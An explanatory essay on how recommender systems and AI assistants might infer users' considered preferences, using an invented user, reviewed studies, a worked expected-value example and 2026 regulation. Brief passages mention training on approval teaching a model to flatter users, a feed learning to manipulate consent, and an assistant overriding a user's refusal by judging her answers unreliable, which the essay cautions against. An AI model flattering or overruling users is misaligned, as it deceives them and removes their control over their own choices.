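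One of the corrections could make the data a worse guide to what the user values. Cen and colleagues write that platforms typically take a user's "ground-truth" behaviour to be whatever gives her the most value at that moment. By that standard, Ruth's skipping the panda is a distortion, and a perfect correction would record that she wanted to watch it. But she skipped it because of how watching it would affect her feed next week, so the skip is better evidence of her considered preference than the view that would replace it.

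## Signals that come closer to considered preference

Even a perfectly corrected log would only help a designer predict what Ruth will do. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms often predict something other than what their designers want. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to identify preferences. A program that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although the hospital wants the judgements they would reach on reflection. Because people click mindlessly and experts get tired, predicting their behaviour more accurately may not help designers identify those preferences or judgements. The paper proposes that algorithms should infer the mental state behind the behaviour.

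*The Inversion Problem* also describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that restocks the kitchen according to what its owner eats. Like the party host with the empty bowl of chips, the pantry has to infer whether its owner wants more.

The radiologist's case is easier in one respect, because a later biopsy can show whether the diagnosis was right. There is no equivalent test for Ruth's evenings, so a method for inferring what she values needs some other check.

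### Anchoring value to "see less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) assume that a user either values a recommendation or doesn't, and that this can't be observed directly. To connect value to behaviour, they choose one action, the *anchor*, whose meaning they think they know. On Twitter they chose the "see less often" button, assuming that users never press it on something they value. They then fitted a model to three days of data on how users responded to notifications about recommended tweets.

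A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose people value half of all notifications, as the researchers assumed, and whether someone presses the button depends only on whether she values the notification. Then for any other action *b*,

*P*(*valued* | *b*) = 1 − ½ × *P*(*button* | *b*) / *P*(*button*)

Suppose people don't value half of their notifications, and press the button only on those. If they press it on 1 per cent of all notifications, they press it on 2 per cent of the half they don't value. If they press it on only 0.2 per cent of the notifications whose tweets they reply to, which is a tenth of that rate, they must have valued about 90 per cent of those. An action is therefore evidence of value if people rarely press the button on the notifications where they take that action.

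Now suppose people press the button on 3 per cent of the notifications they open. The formula gives a probability of −50 per cent, which is impossible. The researchers' simplest model also gave negative values for almost every action. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it and press the button afterwards, so the full model lets the chance of a press depend on whether the person has opened the notification. The table gives some of its estimates.

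| Action | Probability that the user values the tweet |
|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0.77 |
| Staying more than 6 seconds | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.93 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

Staying for twelve seconds counts for slightly more than a reply. Ruth stays for forty seconds on many of her clips, so a feed that used these estimates would rate nearly all of them as valued. The model assumes that if two people open something they don't value, the one who keeps watching is as likely to press "see less often" as the one who leaves. That is doubtful for clips that are hard to stop watching, because the next one starts before Ruth has thought about pressing the button. If she never presses it on clips she later regrets, the model will treat them as valued. The button is better at identifying what annoys people than what they watch against their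 better judgement.

The model also needs an estimate of how opening a notification relates to value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may raise clicks for reasons unrelated to value, so this step partly relies on the assumption the method was meant to replace, that clicks reflect value.

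Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether the estimates looked reasonable. They expected every action except turning notifications off to raise the probability of value, and rejected a model in which most actions lowered it. They also had a good separate reason to reject that model, which ignored that people often open a notification before judging it. But the method was meant partly to find out whether watching a video is evidence of value.

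A 2022 Facebook analysis provides some independent support. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which combines public evidence with a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describes the analysis. Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. A survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent. The survey answers came from a different source than the clicks, so this is good evidence that clicks on negative buttons reveal something about stated preference.

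However, few people use such buttons. Facebook found that people gave negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, and on most platforms no more than a few per cent of people use any ranking control other than "follow". Ruth rarely presses anything, so a model trained on everyone's data would interpret her viewing by the habits of people who do press buttons.

### Inferring value from return visits

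In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use return visits to infer what people value. They assume that a useful session keeps giving a user a reason to return, while the pull of a moreish session soon fades. Their method estimates how moreish and how useful a user finds different kinds of item from the times of the user's visits and the items seen on each. It doesn't use likes or viewing time to estimate the user's tastes.

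At time *t*, the rate at which she returns is

*rate*(*t*) = μ + Σ [*m* β₁ exp(−β₁(*t* − *s*)) + *n* β₂ exp(−β₂(*t* − *s*))]

The sum runs over her earlier sessions, *s* is the time of each, and μ is the baseline rate. Each session directly triggers an average of *m* further visits through impulse and *n* through usefulness, and these effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. The method assumes that impulse fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

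Suppose we measure time in days, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A session of clips has *m* = 0.4 and *n* = 0.1, and a session of news reports has *m* = 0.1 and *n* = 0.4.

| Session | Further visits in all | In the first six hours | After the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| News reports | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both sessions lead to the same number of visits, but at different times. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would separate the effects of usefulness and moreishness, provided that the effects fade at different rates and the sessions are varied enough. In simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users the most utility possible. Ranking by usefulness and moreishness combined, as a stand-in for engagement, gave them little more than half that when the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of users'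 tastes were very poor.

The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it assumes that the slow effect is usefulness. Habits can also have slow effects. In the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people who were paid to use their phones less kept using them less after the payments stopped. If Ruth reaches for her phone at eleven out of habit after three years of watching clips, the method may count the clips as useful. It may also undervalue a video that shows her how to fix her earphones for good, because the video can be very useful and give her no reason to return.

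Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. They still expect the method to point in the right direction across many users, because earlier research found that people tend to keep using services they find useful. That is a reasonable hope for the average user, but it offers less reassurance about Ruth, whose habit we are trying to interpret.

The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. If Ruth opened the app ten times a day, she would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, which would help if the platform could identify them. Their proof also requires that what she sees on one visit doesn't depend on when she visited before. A feed that removes posts she has already seen breaks that condition.

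The researchers tested only users simulated from their own model, so the results could not show whether real people's return visits reflect what they value. A platform could also misuse the idea. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company trying to maximise its daily users might make sessions more engaging, so that impulse keeps bringing people back.

### Survey answers and quality ratings

Platforms can also ask a random sample of users about individual posts, for instance whether a post was worth their time. They then train a model to predict the answer for every user and post, and add the prediction to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. Random sampling makes the answers more representative than button presses, which come mostly from a small and unusual group of people. The method depends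 on people thinking more about what is worthwhile when they answer than when they scroll. Anwar and colleagues make the same assumption about ratings.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. At that level, if people would say yes to half of all posts and the model predicted yes for half of them, it would be right about 60 per cent of the time. Such predictions can still improve a feed that chooses from thousands of posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, people's actual answers for the 1 per cent of posts with the highest predictions would average about half a standard deviation above the overall average. But a prediction this weak is little evidence about any particular clip of Ruth's.

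Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Participants at the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Many posts pass as "worth your time" because the bar is low. Cunningham and colleagues also observe that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question it can use to justify a more controversial change. A survey chosen that way is not an independent check on the change.

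Ruth might honestly say that each of forty clips was worth thirty seconds and still think the evening was too long. Her answers about single posts wouldn't show this. Some platforms ask about a whole session at the start of the next one, which would let Ruth judge last night's viewing before tonight's clips begin. However, if she had stopped opening the app, she would never see the question.

*Quality ratings* come from paid raters, trained classifiers or simple rules rather than from the user, and each item gets the same score for every viewer. Using them assumes that people would, on reflection, prefer items that score well. This is plausible for clickbait, which disappoints most people who click on it, but less so for the silly jokes Ruth sends her brother, which a rater might mark down even though she is glad of them.

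Several companies have tested such signals on live platforms. The table gives results from the review, with a dash where the review has no figure.

| Change to ranking | Effect on use | Effect on what people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality scores for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month; activity lower after two years | – |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks; higher than in the comparison group after three months | – |
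| Facebook favoured "meaningful social interactions" (2018) | – | 0.5% more people gave the highest satisfaction rating; no difference in general well-being |
| Facebook added predicted dislike (2022) | – | "Worth your time" up 3.3% |

In the first two tests, the effect on use changed direction over time. Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could reject a change that would have increased use in the long run. These results also give some support to the idea behind the return-based method, since people eventually used the platforms more when they saw less low-quality material. The results don't show that people were more satisfied.

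The effects on satisfaction were small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most ranking changes don't move overall satisfaction enough for a platform to detect it. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers was correlated with long-term use, but the review found no clear public evidence of this. All four tests date from 2022 or earlier, and the review doesn't include published figures for both satisfaction and use for any of them. So the tests don't show how much use, if any, a platform would have to give up to make its users more satisfied.

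### Language models that infer motives

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to carry out the proposal to infer mental states. The software takes screenshots as a person uses her computer, and one model describes what she did. A second model looks for descriptions that form a pattern or conflict with each other, and proposes a motive that would explain them. It does this within each day and then across days. The same observation can support several motives.

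In one of the paper's examples, a student has ChatGPT do her homework even though she wants to learn the subject. A system that copied her behaviour would do more of her homework, but one that took her many commitments into account might instead set aside time in her calendar for learning.

This approach could use evidence that a feed's log leaves out. If Ruth used the app on her computer, the screenshots could show her setting the time limit, overriding it, sending jokes to her brother and looking up whether screens affect sleep.

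The researchers ran two small studies. In the first, nine people rated 174 statements about themselves, some from the new method and some from an earlier system that reports plainer observations. In the second, twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. The agent had access to either their inferred motives or only the context of the task.

| Question | Scale | With inferred motives | Comparison |
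|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement reveal something important about who I am? | −3 to 3 | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is the statement accurate? | −3 to 3 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| Does the action address my underlying needs? | 1 to 7 | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| Is the action immediately useful? | 1 to 7 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the statements are deeper without being less accurate. However, the plainer observations were more accurate on average. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but a study of nine people is too small to show that the two kinds of statement are equally accurate. The result for underlying needs is more encouraging, because people were judging what the agent would do for them and found it no less immediately useful.

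Some of the system's mistakes are the kind that would matter for Ruth. It detected that one man's cooking with friends took time from his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less. Another participant found that some of the statements about her described only how she was during spring break. A third thought some of the statements were "dramatized".

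The main check was whether people agreed with what the system wrote about them. One participant said that a therapist would need several meetings to reach one of its conclusions. But people also accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In a demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and most rated it a good description of themselves. A useful control would show participants some motives inferred from another person's screen. If they rated those almost as highly as their own, their agreement would be weak evidence that the system's inferences were accurate.

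A language model might suggest that Ruth watches clips to put off thinking about work, which would be a reason to show her fewer, or that she is looking for jokes that keep her close to her brother, which would be a reason to find her funnier ones. Both explanations fit her watching forty clips a night, and she might accept either.

More screenshots might not settle this, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't reveal what someone wants without assumptions about how wants lead to actions. The language model has presumably absorbed many such assumptions from human writing. They help it ignore absurd explanations, such as that Ruth hates clips and acts to get what she hates. But it may also have absorbed from the same writing the view that serious adults should read long articles. Training it on whether Ruth agrees with its explanations could make matters worse, since Williams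 and colleagues found that training on approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a feed could use inferred motives, for example by showing fewer boastful posts to someone who tends to compare herself with her peers. They did not test this. They recommend involving users in forming the explanations, because an outside observer will always miss some context.

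### Instructions in the user's own words

Ruth could also tell the system what she wants. Lazar and colleagues propose a language-model recommender that would keep a description of her preferences, which she could read and correct, and a record of what her feed had recently shown her. With that record, it could follow an instruction such as "five or six jokes, then stop", which a system that scores each post separately cannot do.

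Researchers have begun to build systems of this general kind. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a way to control a recommender in natural language. Zhao and colleagues cite two systems from 2026. Bonsai builds personalised feeds around people's intentions, and Alexandria offers a library of values for re-ranking social media feeds in real time.

These systems start from stated preference. They come closer to considered preference if people write their instructions when nothing is competing for their attention, and revise them after seeing the results. Ruth would probably begin by asking for long news articles. If she then opened none of them, she could ask for ten-minute reports and a few jokes instead.

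There is some evidence that people like feeds built around stated values. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study found the feeds they had built more satisfying and higher in quality than one sorted by engagement. But they were judging their own work, which they had made for an invented character. People may also like a feed they have just designed but grow bored with it after a month.

Getting people to write instructions at all may be harder. Participants in the workshop thought language models could make controls more flexible, but doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences. Use of a control also depends heavily on its default. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Meta document on a setting that hides like counts on posts. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned it on themselves, but when it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. Neither figure shows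 how many people wanted to hide like counts, and low use of a written control would be equally hard to interpret.

An assistant could reduce the effort by drafting the description from Ruth's behaviour and asking her to correct it. That seems better than relying on her behaviour or her own account alone, because she can reject a motive that isn't hers and the assistant can point out something she hadn't noticed. But she might accept a plausible draft to avoid correcting it. The assistant should therefore show her at least two explanations and how each would change her feed, since she may find it easier to choose between two versions of an evening's feed than to judge a description of her character.

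### What would count as an independent check

Milli, Belli and Hardt list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid, which they take from a handbook on educational and psychological testing:

- The behaviour it uses covers enough of what we want to measure.
- People behave that way for the reasons the method assumes.
- Its parts are related in the way we would expect.
- It agrees with other measures where it should.
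- Using it has good results.

Their own test provides only the third kind. Facebook's test of predicted dislike provides some of the fourth, because the survey answers were separate from the clicks. Ratings of the AI agent's proposed actions are an early form of the fifth, but people gave most of these ratings before the agent had done anything.

Agreement between signals is weaker evidence when they share an error. If the feed has given Ruth a lasting taste for restoration videos, she won't press "see less often" on them, she will return for more, and she will say they were worth her time. All three signals will agree, but none can show whether she would have wanted the videos without the feed.

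A better test would be based on the definition of considered preference. An experimenter could give people like Ruth a wider range of options, accurate information about their recent evenings and an enforced time limit, then see what they choose over a few months. Each method would have to predict those choices beforehand from ordinary data. The most informative participants would be those for whom the methods make different predictions, such as someone who returns every night but says the next morning that she wishes she hadn't.

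This test wouldn't be fully independent either, because the experimenter would have to decide which options are fair and how firm to make the limit. But it would compare the methods with choices made in conditions closer to those in the definition. A method that only predicted Ruth's forty clips would fail if she chose something else.

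## Which target an AI system should act on

If Ruth's revealed, stated, considered and informed preferences differ, a designer with good estimates of all four still has to decide which one the system should serve.

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares six targets for an AI system that works for one person. The table applies them to Ruth.

| Target | What the system does | Attraction | Main difficulty |
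|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ruth tells it to do | She is in charge | It may take her words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by telling it | It understands what she left unsaid | She may intend something mistaken or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | The data exist, and the system can react at once | People choose things that harm them, and adapt to what they can get |
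| Informed preferences | What she would want if informed and rational | It avoids errors of fact and reasoning | She might still want something harmful |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It won't help her to harm herself | What is good for her may be unfair to others |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | It can combine her wishes with limits such as other people's rights | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

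Gabriel favours values because a moral principle can leave Ruth free to direct the system within limits. He thinks designers need principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and that they don't have to find the true moral theory first. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are only a means to something else. If Ruth says she picks jokes that keep her close to her brother, a system can use that criterion.

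### Following what Ruth does

The argument for using her behaviour goes like this:

1. Adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like, even unwisely.
2. Ruth's behaviour costs her time, so it is harder to fake than an answer to a survey.
3. A system that departs from her behaviour has to rely on someone else's view of what she should want.
4. The system should therefore give her what she chooses.

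Judging a feed by users' revealed preferences rewards it for changing their behaviour. If a new version of autoplay takes Ruth from thirty clips a night to forty, this standard implies that she now wants more clips and that the company serves her better by supplying them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align an AI system with people's values, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Gabriel adds that they are reliable only for choices people face, which leaves out rare but important situations such as emergencies.

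Someone who defends using behaviour as the target can reply that the system should look beyond the feed, at the time limit Ruth set or the magazine she pays for. That would be better evidence, but someone would then have to decide which of her choices count, which gives up much of what made the argument attractive. Her behaviour would still be a useful check on that person's judgement. If Ruth has had twenty good chances to open a long article, at different times of day, and has taken none, a system should stop assuming that she wants one.

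### Following what she would choose in better conditions

Stated preference has a simple argument behind it, which is that Ruth has more right than anyone else to say what she wants. But her answers depend on the question and on how she would like to see herself. Considered preference keeps her in charge while improving the conditions in which she decides:

1. Ruth chooses less well when she is tired, misinformed or short of good options.
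2. Improving those conditions doesn't replace her aims with anyone else's.
3. A designer can partly create the better conditions and see what she chooses.
4. The system should therefore aim at what she would choose in them.

Lazar and colleagues give a related reason. They value *attentional agency*, a person's ability to direct her attention deliberately and for reasons, and argue that current recommenders weaken it. But they don't conclude that platforms should abandon ranking, because a chronological feed would demand too much of this ability. Ruth would have to find everything herself, and new posts would bury slightly older ones that matter more to her, especially if her friends live in other time zones. Someone who thought carefully about her feed might well want help with it.

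One objection is that the designer can build his own opinions into the conditions. If his "fair range of options" contains forty newspapers and one comedian, Ruth will look like a serious reader. If "enough self-control" means the app locks after half an hour, she can't choose forty clips.

He can reduce this problem by trying several reasonable set-ups and letting Ruth help design them. If she stops after about half an hour in all of them, his opinions explain little of the result. If her choices vary a lot, she may have no single considered preference, and he should tell her so instead of picking the one he likes. This reply works fairly well because he can publish the conditions and other people can dispute them. But it doesn't cover everything people care about. Lazar and colleagues point out that someone may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate but never be offered an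 option to click that would express that wish.

### Following what she would want if informed

Informed preference is the most ambitious of these targets. The argument for it starts from ordinary mistakes:

1. If Ruth wants something only because she has the facts wrong, giving it to her may not serve her.
2. An AI system may know facts that she doesn't, such as how late viewing affects her sleep.
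3. If it can predict what she would want after learning them, it needn't wait for her to learn them.
4. The system should therefore act on that prediction.

Philosophers have questioned why an idealised Ruth's wishes should have authority over the actual Ruth's. A more immediate problem for a designer is that nobody can check the prediction. Suppose the system predicts that an informed Ruth would stop at half past eleven, and the actual Ruth disagrees. The system can treat every objection she makes as a result of her ignorance. She also couldn't tell an honest mistake from a company's self-serving claim that an informed Ruth would want more of its product.

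The best reply is that the system should give her the facts about her evenings, which would fit into two sentences. If they change her mind, the system can act on what she now wants, and if they don't, that is evidence against its prediction. It can present them at lunchtime, when a warning about tiredness is more likely to have an effect. Informed preference then helps determine which facts to mention, but doesn't justify acting against her wishes. This reply fails when there is no time to inform the user. Gabriel notes that very fast systems may have to make sound decisions without continuous human direction, but choosing the next clip is not that urgent.

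Information also doesn't determine what to do about a taste the feed has created. Gabriel observes that a fully informed person could still have any aim, including a harmful one.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

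1. People construct their preferences from values, social norms and the reasons they see in a situation, so preferences vary with the context and change over time.
2. When someone's preferences conflict or change, the preferences themselves can't determine which of them to serve.
3. Deciding that requires a standard for how a system in this role ought to treat people.
4. The system should therefore follow that standard, and use preferences as evidence when applying it.

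They accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks. Someone buying groceries or planning a trip usually knows how to weigh cost against quality, and a system that gets the balance slightly wrong does limited damage. For an assistant that works across a person's whole life, they propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants, and doesn't assume that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is better. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, lets those values change in acceptable ways, and respects other people.

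Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers already do something like this. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and call the result alignment with human preferences. But the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. Designers could extend the method by collecting judgements about how an ideal assistant would behave. They don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and say the people affected should negotiate them.

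A good assistant might tell Ruth that she has gone past her limit on five nights this week, offer two or three ways to change her feed, and apply the one she picks. It would not have to decide whether clips are bad for her.

Critics can object that telling an assistant to be helpful doesn't settle which target it should act on. An assistant that ranks posts still needs an estimate of what Ruth wants to decide whether to show her a clip or an article first, and it must still choose between basing that estimate on her behaviour and basing it on her considered preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. They say the assistant must still learn each user's preferences, separately from learning how to help in light of them.

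Even so, unlike an estimate, the norms determine how the assistant should act when it isn't sure, which is most of the time. People can also agree on a norm such as "tell me before you change my feed" without agreeing about clips, and anyone with access to the records can check whether the assistant kept to it. Nobody can check in the same way whether it correctly predicted what an informed Ruth would want.

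### Informing, asking, changing a default and overriding

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for her own good and without her agreement. An assistant that thinks Ruth watches too many clips has several options, which interfere with her choices to very different degrees.

| Option | Example | What Ruth can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | It tells her at lunchtime that she watched until one in the morning on three nights this week | Everything she could do before |
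| Ask | It asks whether she wants fewer clips after eleven | Decide whether anything changes |
| Change a default | It switches autoplay off and leaves the setting where she can find it | Switch it back on, if she notices and makes the effort |
| Override | It closes the app at half past eleven and refuses to reopen it | Nothing until morning |

An assistant can put pressure on the user even when it only informs her, because it chooses which facts to mention. It does this if it mentions lost sleep every day but never mentions the jokes that made her brother laugh.

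Informing users may also have no effect. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission found TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. The Commission said TikTok needed to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that a feed never ends. This is a reasonable argument for changing defaults, but easy dismissal is weak evidence of failure, because a user may have good reasons to dismiss a reminder. The evidence would be stronger if people who dismissed reminders usually regretted it the next day.

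Defaults are hard to object to in themselves, because every feed has to start with some setting. The company had already made a choice for Ruth when it switched autoplay on. If an assistant switches it off and tells her, it replaces the company's guess about her with its own, which may be better. If it doesn't tell her, it is relying on her not to notice, which is little different from overriding her.

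Whether an override is paternalistic depends on whose decision it was. If Ruth asked the assistant on Monday to lock her feed on Tuesday, it is carrying out her decision, though she may object on Tuesday and someone must then decide which request to follow. If the assistant imposes the lock on its own judgement, it needs much better grounds, such as a serious danger that she doesn't know about, and an hour of lost sleep is not enough. Refusing to help her hurt someone else is different because it protects the other person.

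### Preferences about preferences

A system could find out how Ruth feels about her own tastes instead of guessing which changes she would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose this for recommenders in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. If Ruth enjoys clips but wishes she didn't, Ashton and Franklin call them a guilty pleasure. If she enjoys jokes and is happy that she does, those are a "righteous" pleasure. Her viewing log could look the same in both cases.

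One argument against penalising a recommender for changing people's tastes is that people welcome some changes. Someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to like them because he feels he is missing out, and a feed that gradually changed his taste would give him what he wants. People also care how a change comes about, and may accept a new taste that they acquired by learning but not one that a company gave them on purpose.

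Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking for consent before a recommendation that would change someone's tastes, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers what to expect. The system could also show people what it has inferred. If it infers that Ruth likes 1970s musicals and she says this doesn't match her general tastes, it can treat last week's viewing as an anomaly.

The proposal is hard to carry out because the system must forecast how each recommendation will affect Ruth. The answers also need careful interpretation. Ashton and Franklin point out that someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it, so Ruth's embarrassment about clips does not mean she wants them removed.

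They also concede that a recommender could shape meta-preferences, though they expect these to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But three years of using a feed could have a greater effect than passing a restaurant. The feed might lead Ruth to think of restoration videos as the hobby of a practical person, and then she would approve of liking them. Asking whether she endorses that approval doesn't help, because the feed could have influenced that judgement too.

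Ashton and Franklin say it is unknown how easily this happens. It probably depends on what the company trains the system to achieve. Training a feed to maximise viewing time would only indirectly reward it for making Ruth approve of her tastes. If the company also rewarded the feed for getting her consent, it could learn to influence her to consent. A designer who uses meta-preferences should therefore keep Ruth's answers about them out of the reward, and compare those answers with any she gave before she joined.

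### Whether to ask first

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of Ruth's answers. Suppose an assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that, on reflection, she would want fewer clips. Cutting them gains her 4 if that is right and loses her 6 if it is wrong, while leaving the feed alone counts as zero. Asking her subtracts 0.5 for the time and annoyance. If her answer is reliable, the assistant cuts the clips only when it should.

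*cut without asking:* 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0

*ask first:* 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3

Now suppose her answer matches what she would want on reflection with probability *q*, whichever that is. If the assistant does what she says, asking is worth

0.7 × *q* × 4 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 6 − 0.5 = 4.6*q* − 2.3

| Ruth's answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| Always right | 2.3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 1.84 |
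| Right 70% of the time | 0.92 |
| Wrong half the time if she wouldn't want fewer clips, otherwise right | 1.4 |
| Wrong half the time if she would want fewer clips, otherwise right | 0.9 |

If Ruth's answers are less than about 72 per cent accurate, asking her is worth less than cutting the clips without asking. The last two rows show that the kind of error also matters. Ruth may say "fewer" because it sounds respectable, and asking is still worth more in that case. But if the assistant asks in the middle of a good clip, she may say "leave it" when she would want fewer on reflection, and then asking is worth less. So the assistant should try asking at a better time before it gives up on asking.

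If *q* is below about 61 per cent, the assistant does better on average by cutting the clips even after Ruth has said no. Because the assistant would also estimate *q*, it could justify overruling her by judging her answers unreliable. A norm that a clear refusal is final would prevent this, though it would also stop the assistant in some cases where it was right.

Asking is also safer if the assistant is wrong about the 0.7 probability. If the true probability is 0.55, cutting without asking loses 0.5 on average, while asking still gains 1.7 if the answer is reliable. With reliable answers, asking is the best option whenever the probability is between 0.125 and about 0.92.

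A third option is to cut the clips, tell Ruth, and let her undo the change with one tap. Suppose she loses only 1 from an unwelcome change if she undoes it, but still loses 6 if she doesn't. If she always undoes it, the expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5, slightly better than asking. But this option beats asking only if she would undo at least 87 per cent of unwelcome changes, which seems optimistic given how rarely people change their settings.

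### What governments have decided

Governments are now writing some of the norms. Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Bill on 25 November 2026, and the law takes effect twelve months later. People over 16 will be able to choose between algorithmically recommended posts and posts from accounts they follow (Khaama Press, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*). Companies that fail in their duties, including protecting children from harmful content, face fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater (The Standard, *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech*). Users can also sue platforms (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The conservative opposition says the law gives the government too much power over speech.

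The law lets the user choose the target. When the government published a draft in September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said of people who want to doomscroll that "that's up to them". Most of the experts in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred a feed without recommendations as the default, but thought that default would be more divisive. The draft required platforms to use a pop-up message to ask users which feed they want. The choice is crude for Ruth, because neither feed offers the mixed half-hour she might choose on reflection.

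Few people may turn off personalised recommendations, even when they can. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which one in five said they would switch them off if they could. The European Union already requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalisation, and an official told reporters that 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). The two figures come from different groups of people, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Inertia may explain some of it, and so may design, since analysts say that platforms made the European option hard to find.

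The European Commission has examined the design of feeds more closely under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February, it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it reached a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook (Hutchinson, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, 2026). In November, it turned to TikTok's "For You" feed, which it thinks can draw people into a stream of harmful videos and needs redesigning, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok calls the Commission's statements fundamentally inaccurate.

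An official said in November that TikTok should give more weight to explicit signals, such as the "not interested" button, than to engagement. This choice of target ranks what users say above what they do. It would help someone who keeps seeing videos she has rejected, but it would do less for Ruth, who rarely presses any buttons.

By early December 2026 the Commission had made no final decision in any of these cases. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the inquiry into Meta's addictive design was continuing, and that the Commission had fined only Temu, AliExpress and X under the law.
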